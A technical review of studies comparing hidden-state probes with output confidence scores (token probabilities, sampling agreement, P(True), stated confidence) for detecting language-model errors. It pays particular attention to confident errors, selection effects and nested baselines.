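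Comparisons that count yes-or-no decisions can make stated confidence look weaker than it is. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to their answers. For Llama 2 7B, these words matched the answer's correctness 45% of the time, compared with 73% for perplexity. But the researchers had chosen the perplexity threshold using similar labeled questions, and the model was wrong on 70% of the test questions, so calling every answer uncertain would have scored 70%.

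Training can also make stated confidence a much better predictor of correctness. Xi and colleagues had the probe score Qwen3-14B's answers, replaced the confidence written in those answers with the probe's scores, and trained the base version of the model on the edited answers. The new model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.928 on TriviaQA, up from 0.825 and close to the probe's 0.948. The probe's original lead therefore came from training that the stated confidence had not received, as well as from its access to activations.

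Token probabilities can be a weaker signal than stated confidence. In the original Qwen3-14B, the average probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of only 0.636, well below that of stated confidence. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer in its chain of thought before it writes the final one, so the answer tokens get high probabilities whether or not the reasoning was sound. Xi and colleagues also fitted a classifier to token probability, stated confidence, the length of the reasoning and the number of hesitations in it. The classifier was a stronger baseline than stated confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.858, but the probe still beat it by 0.09.

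## Tests on answers the model gives confidently

Average results over all of a model's answers combine errors that are easy to catch with errors that are hard to catch. If a model gives six different answers in ten tries at a question, the low agreement is already a sign of doubt, and a probe that also flags the question adds nothing. Some researchers have therefore kept only the answers that an output score rates as certain and tested whether a probe can still tell the wrong ones from the right ones.

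If every answer in the selected group came out the same in all eight resamples, agreement is 1 for all of them. Every comparison between a wrong answer and a right one is then a tie, so agreement has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A probe that reaches 0.7 in this group must be using information that the agreement score lacks. But another output score, such as the token probabilities, might contain that information, so the probe has to be compared with the other scores within the group as well.

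### How often models are certain and wrong

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model makes with certainty even though it can answer the question. They asked each question six times and kept it only if all six answers matched the reference exactly. They then asked it again with a different introduction, for example in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project, and collected the answers that were now wrong. They measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2 on two large sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

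Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. The cutoff for "certain" was the value that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so this percentage is the share of errors that the score misses at its best threshold, and any imperfect detector misses some. The raw probabilities are more informative. About 20% of the errors made by Mistral's instruct version had a first-token probability of 0.9 or higher, while about 20% of the base version's errors had a probability of 0.5 or higher. This suggests that instruction training made the token probabilities a worse guide to correctness.

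The same team's *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 56 ordinary introductions that human raters judged to be neutral. The models gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they could answer, depending on the model, the dataset and the style of introduction. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, 9% to 43% were given with certainty.

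To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted the models' activations along a vector pointing from wrong answers towards right ones. On TriviaQA this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered before, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions it had never answered. This supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained.

High-certainty errors also recurred across introductions more often than random sets of errors did. The least certain errors recurred more often than chance too, though less than the most certain ones, so recurrence doesn't make high-certainty errors a special class. Some of the overlap must occur because a model's certainty about a given question is similar however the question is introduced.

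*HACK* then compared detectors by the share of confident errors they caught. Methods based on the variety or entropy of sampled answers did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. A logistic regression probe on the 15th layer did nearly as well on confident errors as on errors in general. The probe did best when confident errors made up 65% of its training set, beating existing methods by 1% to 5%. But Simhi and colleagues had used output scores to pick out the confident errors, so detectors built on similar scores were bound to do badly on them. They also list their use of induced errors as a main limitation, since errors that arise naturally may have other causes.

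Misleading documents can also produce confident errors. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages that accompany factual questions to include plausible falsehoods. Three models that had mostly answered correctly without a passage then answered many questions wrongly with little sign of uncertainty. However, the paper plots uncertainty averaged over each answer's most confident tokens, which would be low for almost any answer. Zhou et al. also report that probes on the hidden states of the most uncertain tokens detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty measures did.

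### A test on financial filings

Wang ran the most detailed test of this kind, on errors the models made without any prompting trick. The questions came from two benchmarks built on real company filings. FinQA requires several steps of calculation over a long excerpt, while TAT-QA is easier and often asks for a figure already in a table. Wang removed questions without a numerical answer and those with excerpts over 2,800 tokens, which left 6,105 FinQA and 1,138 TAT-QA questions. The models were Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B. Each wrote out its reasoning and ended with a number.

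Wang then sampled eight more answers to the same question and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it within the grader's 2% tolerance. To save computing time, Wang resampled every wrong FinQA answer but only 1,500 right ones per model, and gave the right ones more weight when estimating how common each outcome was. The last two columns below are calculated from Wang's counts.

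| Model (FinQA) | Answers that are right | Answers that are confident | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that are wrong | Errors that are confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 82% | 19% | 23% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 36% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 44% |

Confident errors therefore make up most of Qwen's errors but only a small share of Llama's, because Llama usually gives inconsistent answers to the same question when it is wrong.

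The probe was a logistic regression on hidden states averaged over the whole answer, taken from a layer two-thirds of the way up the model. Wang compared it with four output scores that take little compute: the average log-probability of all the tokens, the average and minimum log-probability of the tokens in the final number, and P(True). Wang also trained a classifier on all four scores as a fitted output baseline.

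Wang evaluated all the trained detectors with five-fold cross-validation, so no classifier scored an answer it had trained on. TAT-QA's 1,138 questions cover only 278 documents, so a random split would have put questions about the same document in both training and test data. Wang found that this leak changed AUROC by up to 0.04, and avoided it by keeping each document's questions in the same fold.

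The table gives AUROCs for the trained combination of output scores and for the probe.

| Questions and model | All: combination | All: probe | Confident: combination | Confident: probe | Unsure: combination | Unsure: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen | 0.705 | 0.786 | 0.646 | 0.766 | 0.655 | 0.722 |
| FinQA, Llama | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.540 | 0.701 | 0.711 | 0.730 |
| FinQA, Gemma | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.646 | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.715 |
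| TAT-QA, Qwen | 0.735 | 0.732 | 0.642 | 0.687 | 0.715 | 0.697 |
| TAT-QA, Llama | 0.758 | 0.751 | 0.617 | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.658 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma | 0.704 | 0.733 | 0.602 | 0.684 | 0.621 | 0.543 |

Across all answers, the probe and the combination performed similarly in four of the six rows. Sampling agreement scored higher than both for Llama on FinQA, where its AUROC was 0.820 compared with the probe's 0.764, and for Llama and Gemma on TAT-QA. Its AUROC for Qwen on FinQA was only 0.651, as expected for a model that repeats most of its errors.

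Among confident FinQA answers, the best single output score had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62. The probe beat it by 0.151 for both Qwen and Llama and by 0.131 for Gemma, and beat the trained combination by 0.109 to 0.161. The 95% intervals for these differences all exclude zero. The probe's lead was larger than on all answers only because the output scores got worse, since the probe itself did slightly worse too. For Llama, the combination's AUROC fell from 0.749 on all answers to 0.540 on confident ones.

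The TAT-QA results are much less certain, because only 44 to 74 confident answers were wrong. The probe led the best single score by 0.06 to 0.12, but two of the three intervals include zero. Among unsure answers on FinQA, the probe led the combination only slightly, and for Llama and Gemma the lead could be due to chance. Among unsure answers on TAT-QA, the combination led for all three models.

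The FinQA result doesn't depend much on the definition of "confident". When only six of the eight samples had to match, instead of all eight, the probe led by 0.11 to 0.13. The result also holds without the answers in which the model declined to give a figure, which any detector can easily spot. These made up 4% to 10% of the confident errors, and removing them changed the lead by about 0.01.

### What the probe may be reading

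Two controls show how well a probe can do on this task without information about the model's confidence. The first is a probe on a copy of a model with random weights, which can draw only on the text and reaches an AUROC of 0.625. That is as high as the AUROC of the best single output score among confident answers, although the two figures come from different groups of answers.

The second comes from Wang's comparison of layers. On FinQA, a probe on the token embeddings, before the first layer, scored 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for probes from the two-thirds layer upwards. An average of token embeddings records roughly which words and digits an answer contains and how often, but not their order. A probe can therefore achieve more than half of the later layers' margin over chance from the vocabulary of the written reasoning. Wang does not give the corresponding figure for confident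 answers alone, and the study does not include a text-only detector.

A pre-generation probe also did well, reaching 0.70 to 0.73 on confident FinQA answers using only the question and the filing. Adding the answer improved this by 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and by almost nothing for Llama. So most of the probe's advantage over the output scores is available before the model starts to answer. That advantage could come from an internal signal that the model is likely to go wrong, or from the difficulty of the question, which anyone could estimate from the length of the table or the number of steps required.

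Wang sorted the errors by comparing the model's written reasoning with the benchmark's own solution. In a computation error, the reasoning contains all the right figures but the result is wrong. In a selection error, at least one of the needed figures is missing, for instance because the model read the wrong year. In a sign error, the answer has the right size but the wrong sign. The AUROCs below are for separating each type of error from right answers the model gave confidently.

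| Type of error | Share of confident errors | Probe | Combination of output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |

The output scores were almost useless for detecting computation errors. A plausible reason is that once a model starts dividing two numbers, it assigns high probability to each digit of the quotient, even if it should have subtracted them. The wrong choice of operation may involve only a few tokens early in the reasoning, and the tokens after it don't look uncertain.

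The result for sign errors is harder to interpret. If a question asks for the decrease in a company's debt, one analyst may write 5 and another −5, and the grader marks any difference in sign as wrong. A probe trained on these labels may have learned which wordings leave the sign ambiguous. That would help predict the benchmark's marks but would reveal little about the model's mistakes. In general, correct answers that are marked wrong tend to be counted as confident errors, because a model that gets a question right usually gives the same answer every time.

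### Sending doubtful answers to a reviewer

A company may have staff to check only a fraction of a model's answers. Wang simulated this by ranking all the FinQA answers by each score and counting the errors among those ranked most suspicious. Wang left out the agreement score because a system with the resources to generate eight extra answers per question would have other options.

When reviewers could check only 20% of Qwen's answers, using the probe to choose them caught 45% of all errors, compared with 38% for the combination and 37% for P(True). Out of 1,000 answers, about 300 of them wrong, a reviewer checking 200 would find about 135 errors with the probe, 111 with P(True) and 60 by choosing at random. For Gemma, the probe caught 44% of errors, the combination 38% and P(True) 32%. For Llama, the probe and the combination each caught 38%, and P(True) caught 36%.

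The differences are larger among confident errors alone. At the same 20% budget, the probe caught 40% of them for Qwen, 26% for Llama and 33% for Gemma, while the combination caught 25%, 11% and 22%. Even for Qwen, most confident errors would still reach the user.

Wang also tried splitting the budget, so that reviewers first saw the answers with the worst output scores and then those with the worst probe scores. This added at most 1.8 percentage points at the 20% budget, a gain that could be due to chance. For Llama, the split lowered the share of confident errors caught to 16%, because most of the budget went to answers that were visibly uncertain.

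### The effect of selecting by agreement

Choosing only answers on which all the samples agree gives every answer the same agreement score, so that score cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The selection also weakens every score correlated with agreement. The output scores would therefore have done worse among confident answers even if they were as good as the probe overall.

This effect can be large. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and an output score flags 60 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. A probe flags the same number of each, and its flags are independent of the output score's within each group. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.70. The output score leaves 40 wrong and 80 right answers unflagged. On these answers alone, its AUROC is 0.50 because it treats them all the same. The probe flags 24 of the 40 and 16 of the 80, so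 its AUROC is still 0.70. It leads by 0.20, although the two detectors are equally good on the full set. Testing only the answers that the probe did not flag would put the output score ahead by 0.20 instead.

The probe's lead of 0.13 to 0.15 among confident answers therefore doesn't measure how much better probes are. The clearest example is Llama, where agreement was by far the best detector over all FinQA answers. Selecting answers by agreement excludes that detector and compares the others on the 13% of Llama's errors that agreement missed.

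However, in the example, the probe would also have dropped to 0.50 if it had flagged the same answers as the output score. In Wang's data it stayed at 0.70 or above on FinQA, so it must use information that eight-sample agreement lacks. This is supported by a further calculation, in which Wang removed everything that a linear combination of the confidence measures could explain and the probe's score still had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.38 with correctness. The selection was based on agreement, not on token probabilities or P(True), so those scores could still have identified confident errors, but they identified few.

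Unanimous samples are also a weaker sign of certainty than they seem. A model that gives the same answer 90% of the time will give it eight times in a row in 43% of cases. Wang's sampling temperature of 0.7 makes unanimity more common still, because it raises the probability of likely tokens. For example, suppose one token decides the answer, and the model gives one option a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2. Sampling at 0.7 raises the 0.8 to 0.88, so all eight samples give that answer 36% of the time, compared with 17% at a temperature of 1. The "confident" group must therefore contain some answers for which the output distribution was uncertain, and the probe may be detecting part of that uncertainty. Taking more samples at a higher temperature would show how much.

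#### Selecting only the errors

The selection effect is stronger if researchers sort the wrong answers by agreement but not the right ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) seem to have done this in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They then built a test set for each kind of error, with the same number of errors in both, and paired the errors with right answers. The table shows the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ.

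| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance in six of the eight tests on self-consistent errors, which is what the design predicts. Every error in the set has an entropy of about 0. If a share q of the right answers varies between samples, those answers look more suspicious than any error, and the remaining comparisons are ties, so

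$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1-q}{2}$$

The AUROC would be 0.36 if 27% of the right answers showed some variation. This figure results from how the test set was built, and a user who received a mixture of both kinds of error would never see semantic entropy perform that badly.

The design may have helped the probes a little. They trained on sets in which the wrong answers were always unanimous and the right answers sometimes weren't, so they could learn to treat signs of doubt as evidence of a right answer. This can't explain much of their lead, since reversing the semantic entropy scores would give at most 0.64. Probes trained on the other dataset also beat every output score in seven of the eight tests.

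Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so confident errors should make up a growing share of the remaining errors. They also ran one model's answers through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen itself. The two models rarely make the same confident errors, so the larger one can often detect the smaller one's mistakes. Simply asking the larger model whether the answer is right might also work, but the main results do not include its P(True).

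Some errors that look certain by one output score may be detectable with another. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Confidence*, combined ordinary output uncertainty with a measure of how stable an answer is over several randomized runs of the model. The combination beat scores based on uncertainty alone on three sets of questions, with larger gains on hallucinations constructed to be deceptive. An answer can have high token probabilities in one run and still change in the next, so a probe that beats token probabilities on such answers may not beat a score that uses repeated runs.

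### Confident errors that probes miss

When Wang's probe was trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the output scores on the new questions. The questions in both financial benchmarks ask for numbers from company filings, and the models and the grader were the same. What the probe learned about confident errors was therefore quite specific to the kind of question.

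*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested a probe much further from its training data. The paper sorts errors by agreement and token probability, and calls those high on both "entrenched". To produce such errors, Chauhan gave Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions that have no answer, and each model made something up for 88% to 93% of them. No output score had an AUROC above 0.59. P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.33 on GPT-4o, which means the model tended to rate its made-up answers as more likely to be true than its acceptable responses.

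Chauhan argues that output scores must fail here "by construction", because an invented answer that is both repeated and probable gives them nothing to detect. This holds for the entrenched errors, which made up only 62% of Llama's responses. Another 27% had high token probabilities but varied between samples.

A probe trained on whether Llama's TriviaQA answers were right did no better on these questions. On the last layer, it scored 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.43 to 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. On the unanswerable questions, probes on layers 8, 16 and 24 scored 0.63, 0.47 and 0.61. Only the layer 8 result was still distinguishable from chance after a correction for testing four layers. Only 36 of Llama's 500 responses counted as correct, so these figures are imprecise and the differences between layers may be noise. The task was also different, because the probe had learned to separate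 right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, whereas the only good response to an unanswerable question is to say that it has no answer.

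## What activations add to a trained combination of output scores

On the financial filings, Wang compared a probe with a classifier trained on four output scores, and which did better depended on the group of answers. This comparison can't show whether the two detectors use the same information. A more direct way to measure what hidden states add is to train a classifier on the output scores, then retrain it with the hidden states included and see how much it improves.

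### The nested test

Statisticians call two models nested when the larger one contains everything in the smaller one. Here the smaller model takes cheap signals s₁ to s_m, such as perplexity, token entropy, answer length and some measure of the question's difficulty. The larger model takes the same signals and adds r, which can be a probe's score or a compressed version of the hidden states:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,p_{\text{base}} = b + \sum_{j} \beta_j s_j, \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,p_{\text{full}} = b' + \sum_{j} \beta'_j s_j + \gamma r$$

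The logit of p is log(p/(1 − p)), so both models are logistic regressions. Researchers fit them to the same labeled answers and test them on the same held-out questions. The gain from the hidden states is the AUROC of the larger model minus that of the smaller one.

A probe can beat each score on its own and still add nothing to a classifier trained on the scores together. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Entropy is high for 50 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, and the question is long for the same numbers of each. Length and entropy are independent among the wrong answers and among the right ones. Either warning sign alone has an AUROC of 0.70. A probe that has learned to count the signs has an AUROC of 0.80, because both signs are present for 25 wrong answers and 1 right one, exactly one for 50 wrong and 18 right, and neither for 25 wrong and 81 right.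 But a classifier trained on entropy and length together also learns to count the signs and reaches 0.80, so adding the probe doesn't improve it.

Conversely, a weak probe with an AUROC of 0.60 would perform worse than either warning sign, but adding it would still improve the combination if it flagged errors that they miss.

The gain in AUROC from adding activations needs its own confidence interval, usually from a paired bootstrap. The researcher draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original. They compute both AUROCs on that sample, record the difference and repeat the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the differences. If a sample contains many easy questions, both AUROCs tend to rise, so the difference usually varies less than either of them. Drawing whole questions rather than single answers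 matters when each question has several answers, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

### A test with physics problems

*Confidence Without Cause* used this design, but its probe predicts whether irrelevant details will change a model's confidence, not whether the answer will be wrong. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the area of the laboratory floor, and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 J whether the floor was 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². But the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 nats lower at 80 m² than at 10 m², a drop of almost two-thirds in probability.

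The researchers wrote 155 such families of four prompts and used algebra software to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer fell by at least 0.5 nats from the first version to any other. Half of the 140 families in the main set were sensitive. The researchers trained a linear probe on the layer 18 activation at the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions, and tested it on 135 families, holding out one family at a time.

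| Predictor of sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Nine cheap features combined | 0.705 |
| Token entropy, fitted to the labels | 0.727 |
| Probe | 0.760 |
| Nine features and hidden states | 0.772 |

The probe's lead over fitted entropy was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141. That interval is too wide to distinguish a useful advantage from a moderate disadvantage. Because an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, it would take around 1,400 families for the interval around a lead of 0.033 to exclude zero.

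Adding hidden states to the nine features raised the AUROC by 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to +0.137. However, the nine features together are a poor baseline because they did worse than entropy alone, which was one of the nine. The others included the number of words in the prompt and the number of symbols in the equation, and with so few families they seem to have added more noise than information. The model with all nine features and the hidden states beat entropy alone by only 0.045. The researchers did not report the simplest nested test, which would compare entropy with and without the hidden states.

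The reported probe is the best of 28 layers, which makes the hidden states seem to add more, and the intervals don't account for that choice. The nine features include the log-probability of the correct answer, which makes the hidden states seem to add less than they would on a new problem, where nobody would have that value.

Adding the hidden states improved the ranking of families but made the probabilities less well calibrated, raising the expected calibration error from 0.106 to 0.171. When thresholds were set to flag 10% of the stable families, fitted entropy missed 64% of the sensitive ones and the probe missed 71%.

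### Putting difficulty in the baseline

A problem's difficulty is often the easiest predictor of model error to obtain, but few studies include it among the output scores. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much leaving it out can matter. It tests Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered logic questions that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

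The first probes were tested on everything the model wrote before its final-answer line. Hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.111 over length and token confidence. But in an audit, 56% of the parseable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe may only have been checking a finished answer. The later tests therefore used only the opening of the reasoning (the first 48 tokens for Ouro-RLTT's logic answers), and only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

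In the first of these tests, hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the mean and minimum log-probability of the tokens. Prompt length and the number of proof steps the question needs reached 0.686 without using the model, so much of the gain over log-probabilities may not require activations.

The author then wrote a new analysis plan and generated answers to 1,164 harder questions. The baseline now included prompt length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The correct option wouldn't be known in practice, but the author included it because the hidden states reveal it. Among wrong answers in the first test, a probe trained to identify the chosen option picked the correct one 70% of the time. The table shows the results, along with those for GSM8K's arithmetic problems, where the probe read 96 tokens, and for a related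 model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, where it read 32.

| Test and baseline | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, log-probabilities only | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | +0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Logic, with question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | +0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| Logic, with question features and the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | +0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |
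| GSM8K, with problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | +0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |
| Logic, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, with question features | 0.689 | 0.653 | 0.709 | +0.021 (−0.034 to 0.076) |

Adding difficulty to the baseline reduced the gain on the logic questions to 0.053, about a third of its former size. Whether this gain is distinguishable from zero depends on how ties were broken when the program split the questions into cross-validation groups. The program broke them arbitrarily, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random ways of breaking them.

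The gain of 0.049 in the third row of the table understates what activations add, because the baseline already contains a hidden state. That gain comes only from the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Together, the hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.077, from 0.681 to 0.758.

The first row is not a true nested comparison. Earlier versions of the study compressed the log-probabilities and hidden states together using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Because there were 24,576 hidden-state values and only a handful of other features, the other features kept just 0.011% of the weight in one dataset. The "combined" model had in effect discarded its baseline features, so its gain was just the difference between two separate detectors. A later version corrected this by compressing only the hidden states and then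 adding the other features.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Even a careful list of question features can leave out something that makes a question hard. A surer way to remove difficulty is to compare a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. The probe's score for answer a to question q can be split into a part d that depends only on the question and a remainder e:

$$s(q,a) = d(q) + e(q,a), \qquad s(q,a_1) - s(q,a_2) = e(q,a_1) - e(q,a_2)$$

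The part d cancels, whether it consists of topic, length, wording or the obscurity of the fact. A detector that measured only question difficulty would give both answers the same score and get an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Xi and colleagues' probe, for example, lost most of its accuracy on TriviaQA when it compared answers to the same question.

This test can use only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If the model repeats the same mistake in every sample, there is no correct sample to compare it with. The test therefore can't show whether probes detect the confident errors on which they led in Wang's experiments.

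On the set of 1,164 logic questions, the probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The baseline's question features are the same for both answers in a pair, so only its token log-probabilities could help tell them apart, and they helped very little. Across all 237 available pairs, scored with probes that had not trained on those questions, the right answer got the better score in 71%.

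The probe may be detecting how soon an answer will reach its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. The conclusions came after the 48 tokens the probe read, so the early reasoning already differed. This difference was also visible in the text, since a simple word-based classifier reading the same tokens ranked 76% of the pairs correctly.

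The result did not repeat elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, and both intervals include the 50% expected by chance. Ouro-RLTT gets about 95% of the GSM8K problems right, which leaves few questions with both right and wrong answers.

#### Confidence in finished programs

Token confidence did much better in a comparison of finished computer programs. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of blanks and fill in and revise many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. They counted a program as correct if it passed its tests, and they used only problems with both passing and failing attempts.

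They also kept the probe from learning which problems were hard. Before fitting it, they subtracted the average hidden state over all attempts at a problem from the hidden state of each attempt. The probe's direction was the average state of the passing programs minus the average state of the failing ones.

For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for average token entropy and 0.798 for a log-probability computed with the program hidden from the model. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 and the program's log-probability scored 0.703.

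The DiffuCoder result comes from 19 problems with five attempts each. Each problem has four or six pairs of passing and failing programs, so reversing one pair would change the average by about 0.01, more than twice the probe's lead. The probe's figure also comes from its best layer, which was chosen on the same data. Miglani and colleagues acknowledge errors in how they computed their intervals and compare only the point estimates.

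At face value, these results still give no evidence that the probe separates good programs from bad ones better than the model's own confidence does. Confidence probably did better here than on the logic questions because it covered the entire program, while the logic baseline covered only the first 48 tokens. But the researchers did not train a model on both signals. The probe and entropy could have nearly equal AUROCs but make different mistakes, in which case a combination would beat either one.

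#### When the other samples are available

The looped-model study also includes a nested test with sampling agreement in the baseline. Each question had four answers, and the baseline used each finished answer's length, log-probability and entropy, the question features, and how many of the other answers agreed with it. The author measured how well the system chose which answers to withhold, using the area under a curve of error rate against the share of questions answered. Adding the early probe improved this area by 0.0004 on the logic questions and worsened it by 0.0004 on GSM8K.

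The probe held some information that agreement lacked. Among logic answers that every other parseable sample agreed with, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so even a good detector could find few errors. The probe's advantage was that it could flag a likely error after 48 tokens, without needing four complete answers.

### Predicting the model's own second thoughts

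A model can also check its answer after writing it, as in P(True). *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states help predict the outcome of such a check beyond what the model's stated confidence and token probabilities already predict. It built on the earlier finding that Gemma 3 27B stores an assessment of its answer at the line break after the answer.

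The model first answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for the answer again. They trained linear probes on layer 30 activations at the line break after the answer, before the request to check it. In the table, "output scores" means a logistic regression on the answer's log-probability and the stated confidence. In the first row, the regression also includes whether the answer was right. In the last two rows, it also includes the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the check.

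| What the detector predicts | Answers | Output scores | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model approves its answer | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.948 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 | 0.931 |
| Whether a changed answer is now right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.605 |

The large gains in the first two rows are in predicting what the model will say, not whether it is right. They are unsurprising, because the model computes its "yes" or "no" from hidden states like these. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the gap between "yes" and "no", so it mostly predicts a score anyone could get by running the check. The check detected errors poorly, because the model approved 68% of its wrong answers as well as 98% of its right ones.

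The last row is the closest to a test of correctness. Among the wrong answers that the model replaced, none of the output scores helped to predict whether the replacement would be right, but the probe helped modestly. Kumaran and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether adding the probe improved the fit of the nested model by more than chance would, and obtained p < 0.01. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 0.679 on the same task, compared with 0.575 for the output scores.

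The probe might have been predicting which questions were easy for the model. To check this, the researchers sampled 20 more answers to each question and added the share of correct answers to the baseline. Adding the probe to this baseline raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934 for predicting whether the second answer was correct. This is a demanding control, because the share of correct answers measures the model's knowledge directly and calculating it requires the answer key. Both AUROCs are probably high because this test also included answers the model left unchanged, most of which were correct both times.

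### Long reasoning traces

In very large samples, even a negligible gain can be statistically significant, which is the opposite of the problem in the physics study. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had about 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They decided in advance that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline that didn't use hidden states by at least 0.05 AUROC.

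The baseline was a classifier on 11 features of the written reasoning, such as the number and length of its sentences, the position of the final answer and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. It reached an AUROC of 0.778 for the smaller model and 0.773 for the larger. The probe, a small transformer that read hidden states from successive steps, reached 0.81 for both. Its lead was statistically significant but smaller than the required margin. Adding the probe's score to the text features also improved their AUROC, with an interval that excludes zero, so the probe captures information those features lack. But the 11 features include no token probabilities, so perplexity or entropy might provide some of that information.

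The strength of the baseline depended on the type of classifier as well as on its features. Subhnil and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, which can learn thresholds and interactions. A logistic regression on the same 11 features did worse, so using it as the baseline would have made the probe's lead look larger.

They also examined which errors the probe caught by having the model continue each failed solution from many points. For some solutions, continuations from every tested point still reached the right answer. Others were recoverable until a particular step, after which almost every continuation failed. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe on the larger model missed 47% of the errors that stayed recoverable and 81% of those that became unrecoverable at a particular step. It also missed 80% of the errors on problems where continuations from the start almost never succeeded.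 The probe was therefore most useful for errors that another attempt might well have fixed.

Hidden states added even less to locating the fatal step. These steps usually came late, so the baseline was a rule that always picked a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. For the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the fatal step in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained on the task did so in 46.3% of cases and did worse than the rule in all ten runs. An average of five such probes did better than the rule by 2.6 percentage points with one way of weighting the training data, but not clearly with another. The labels came from only four to 16 continuations at each point, which may be too few to reveal a small advantage.

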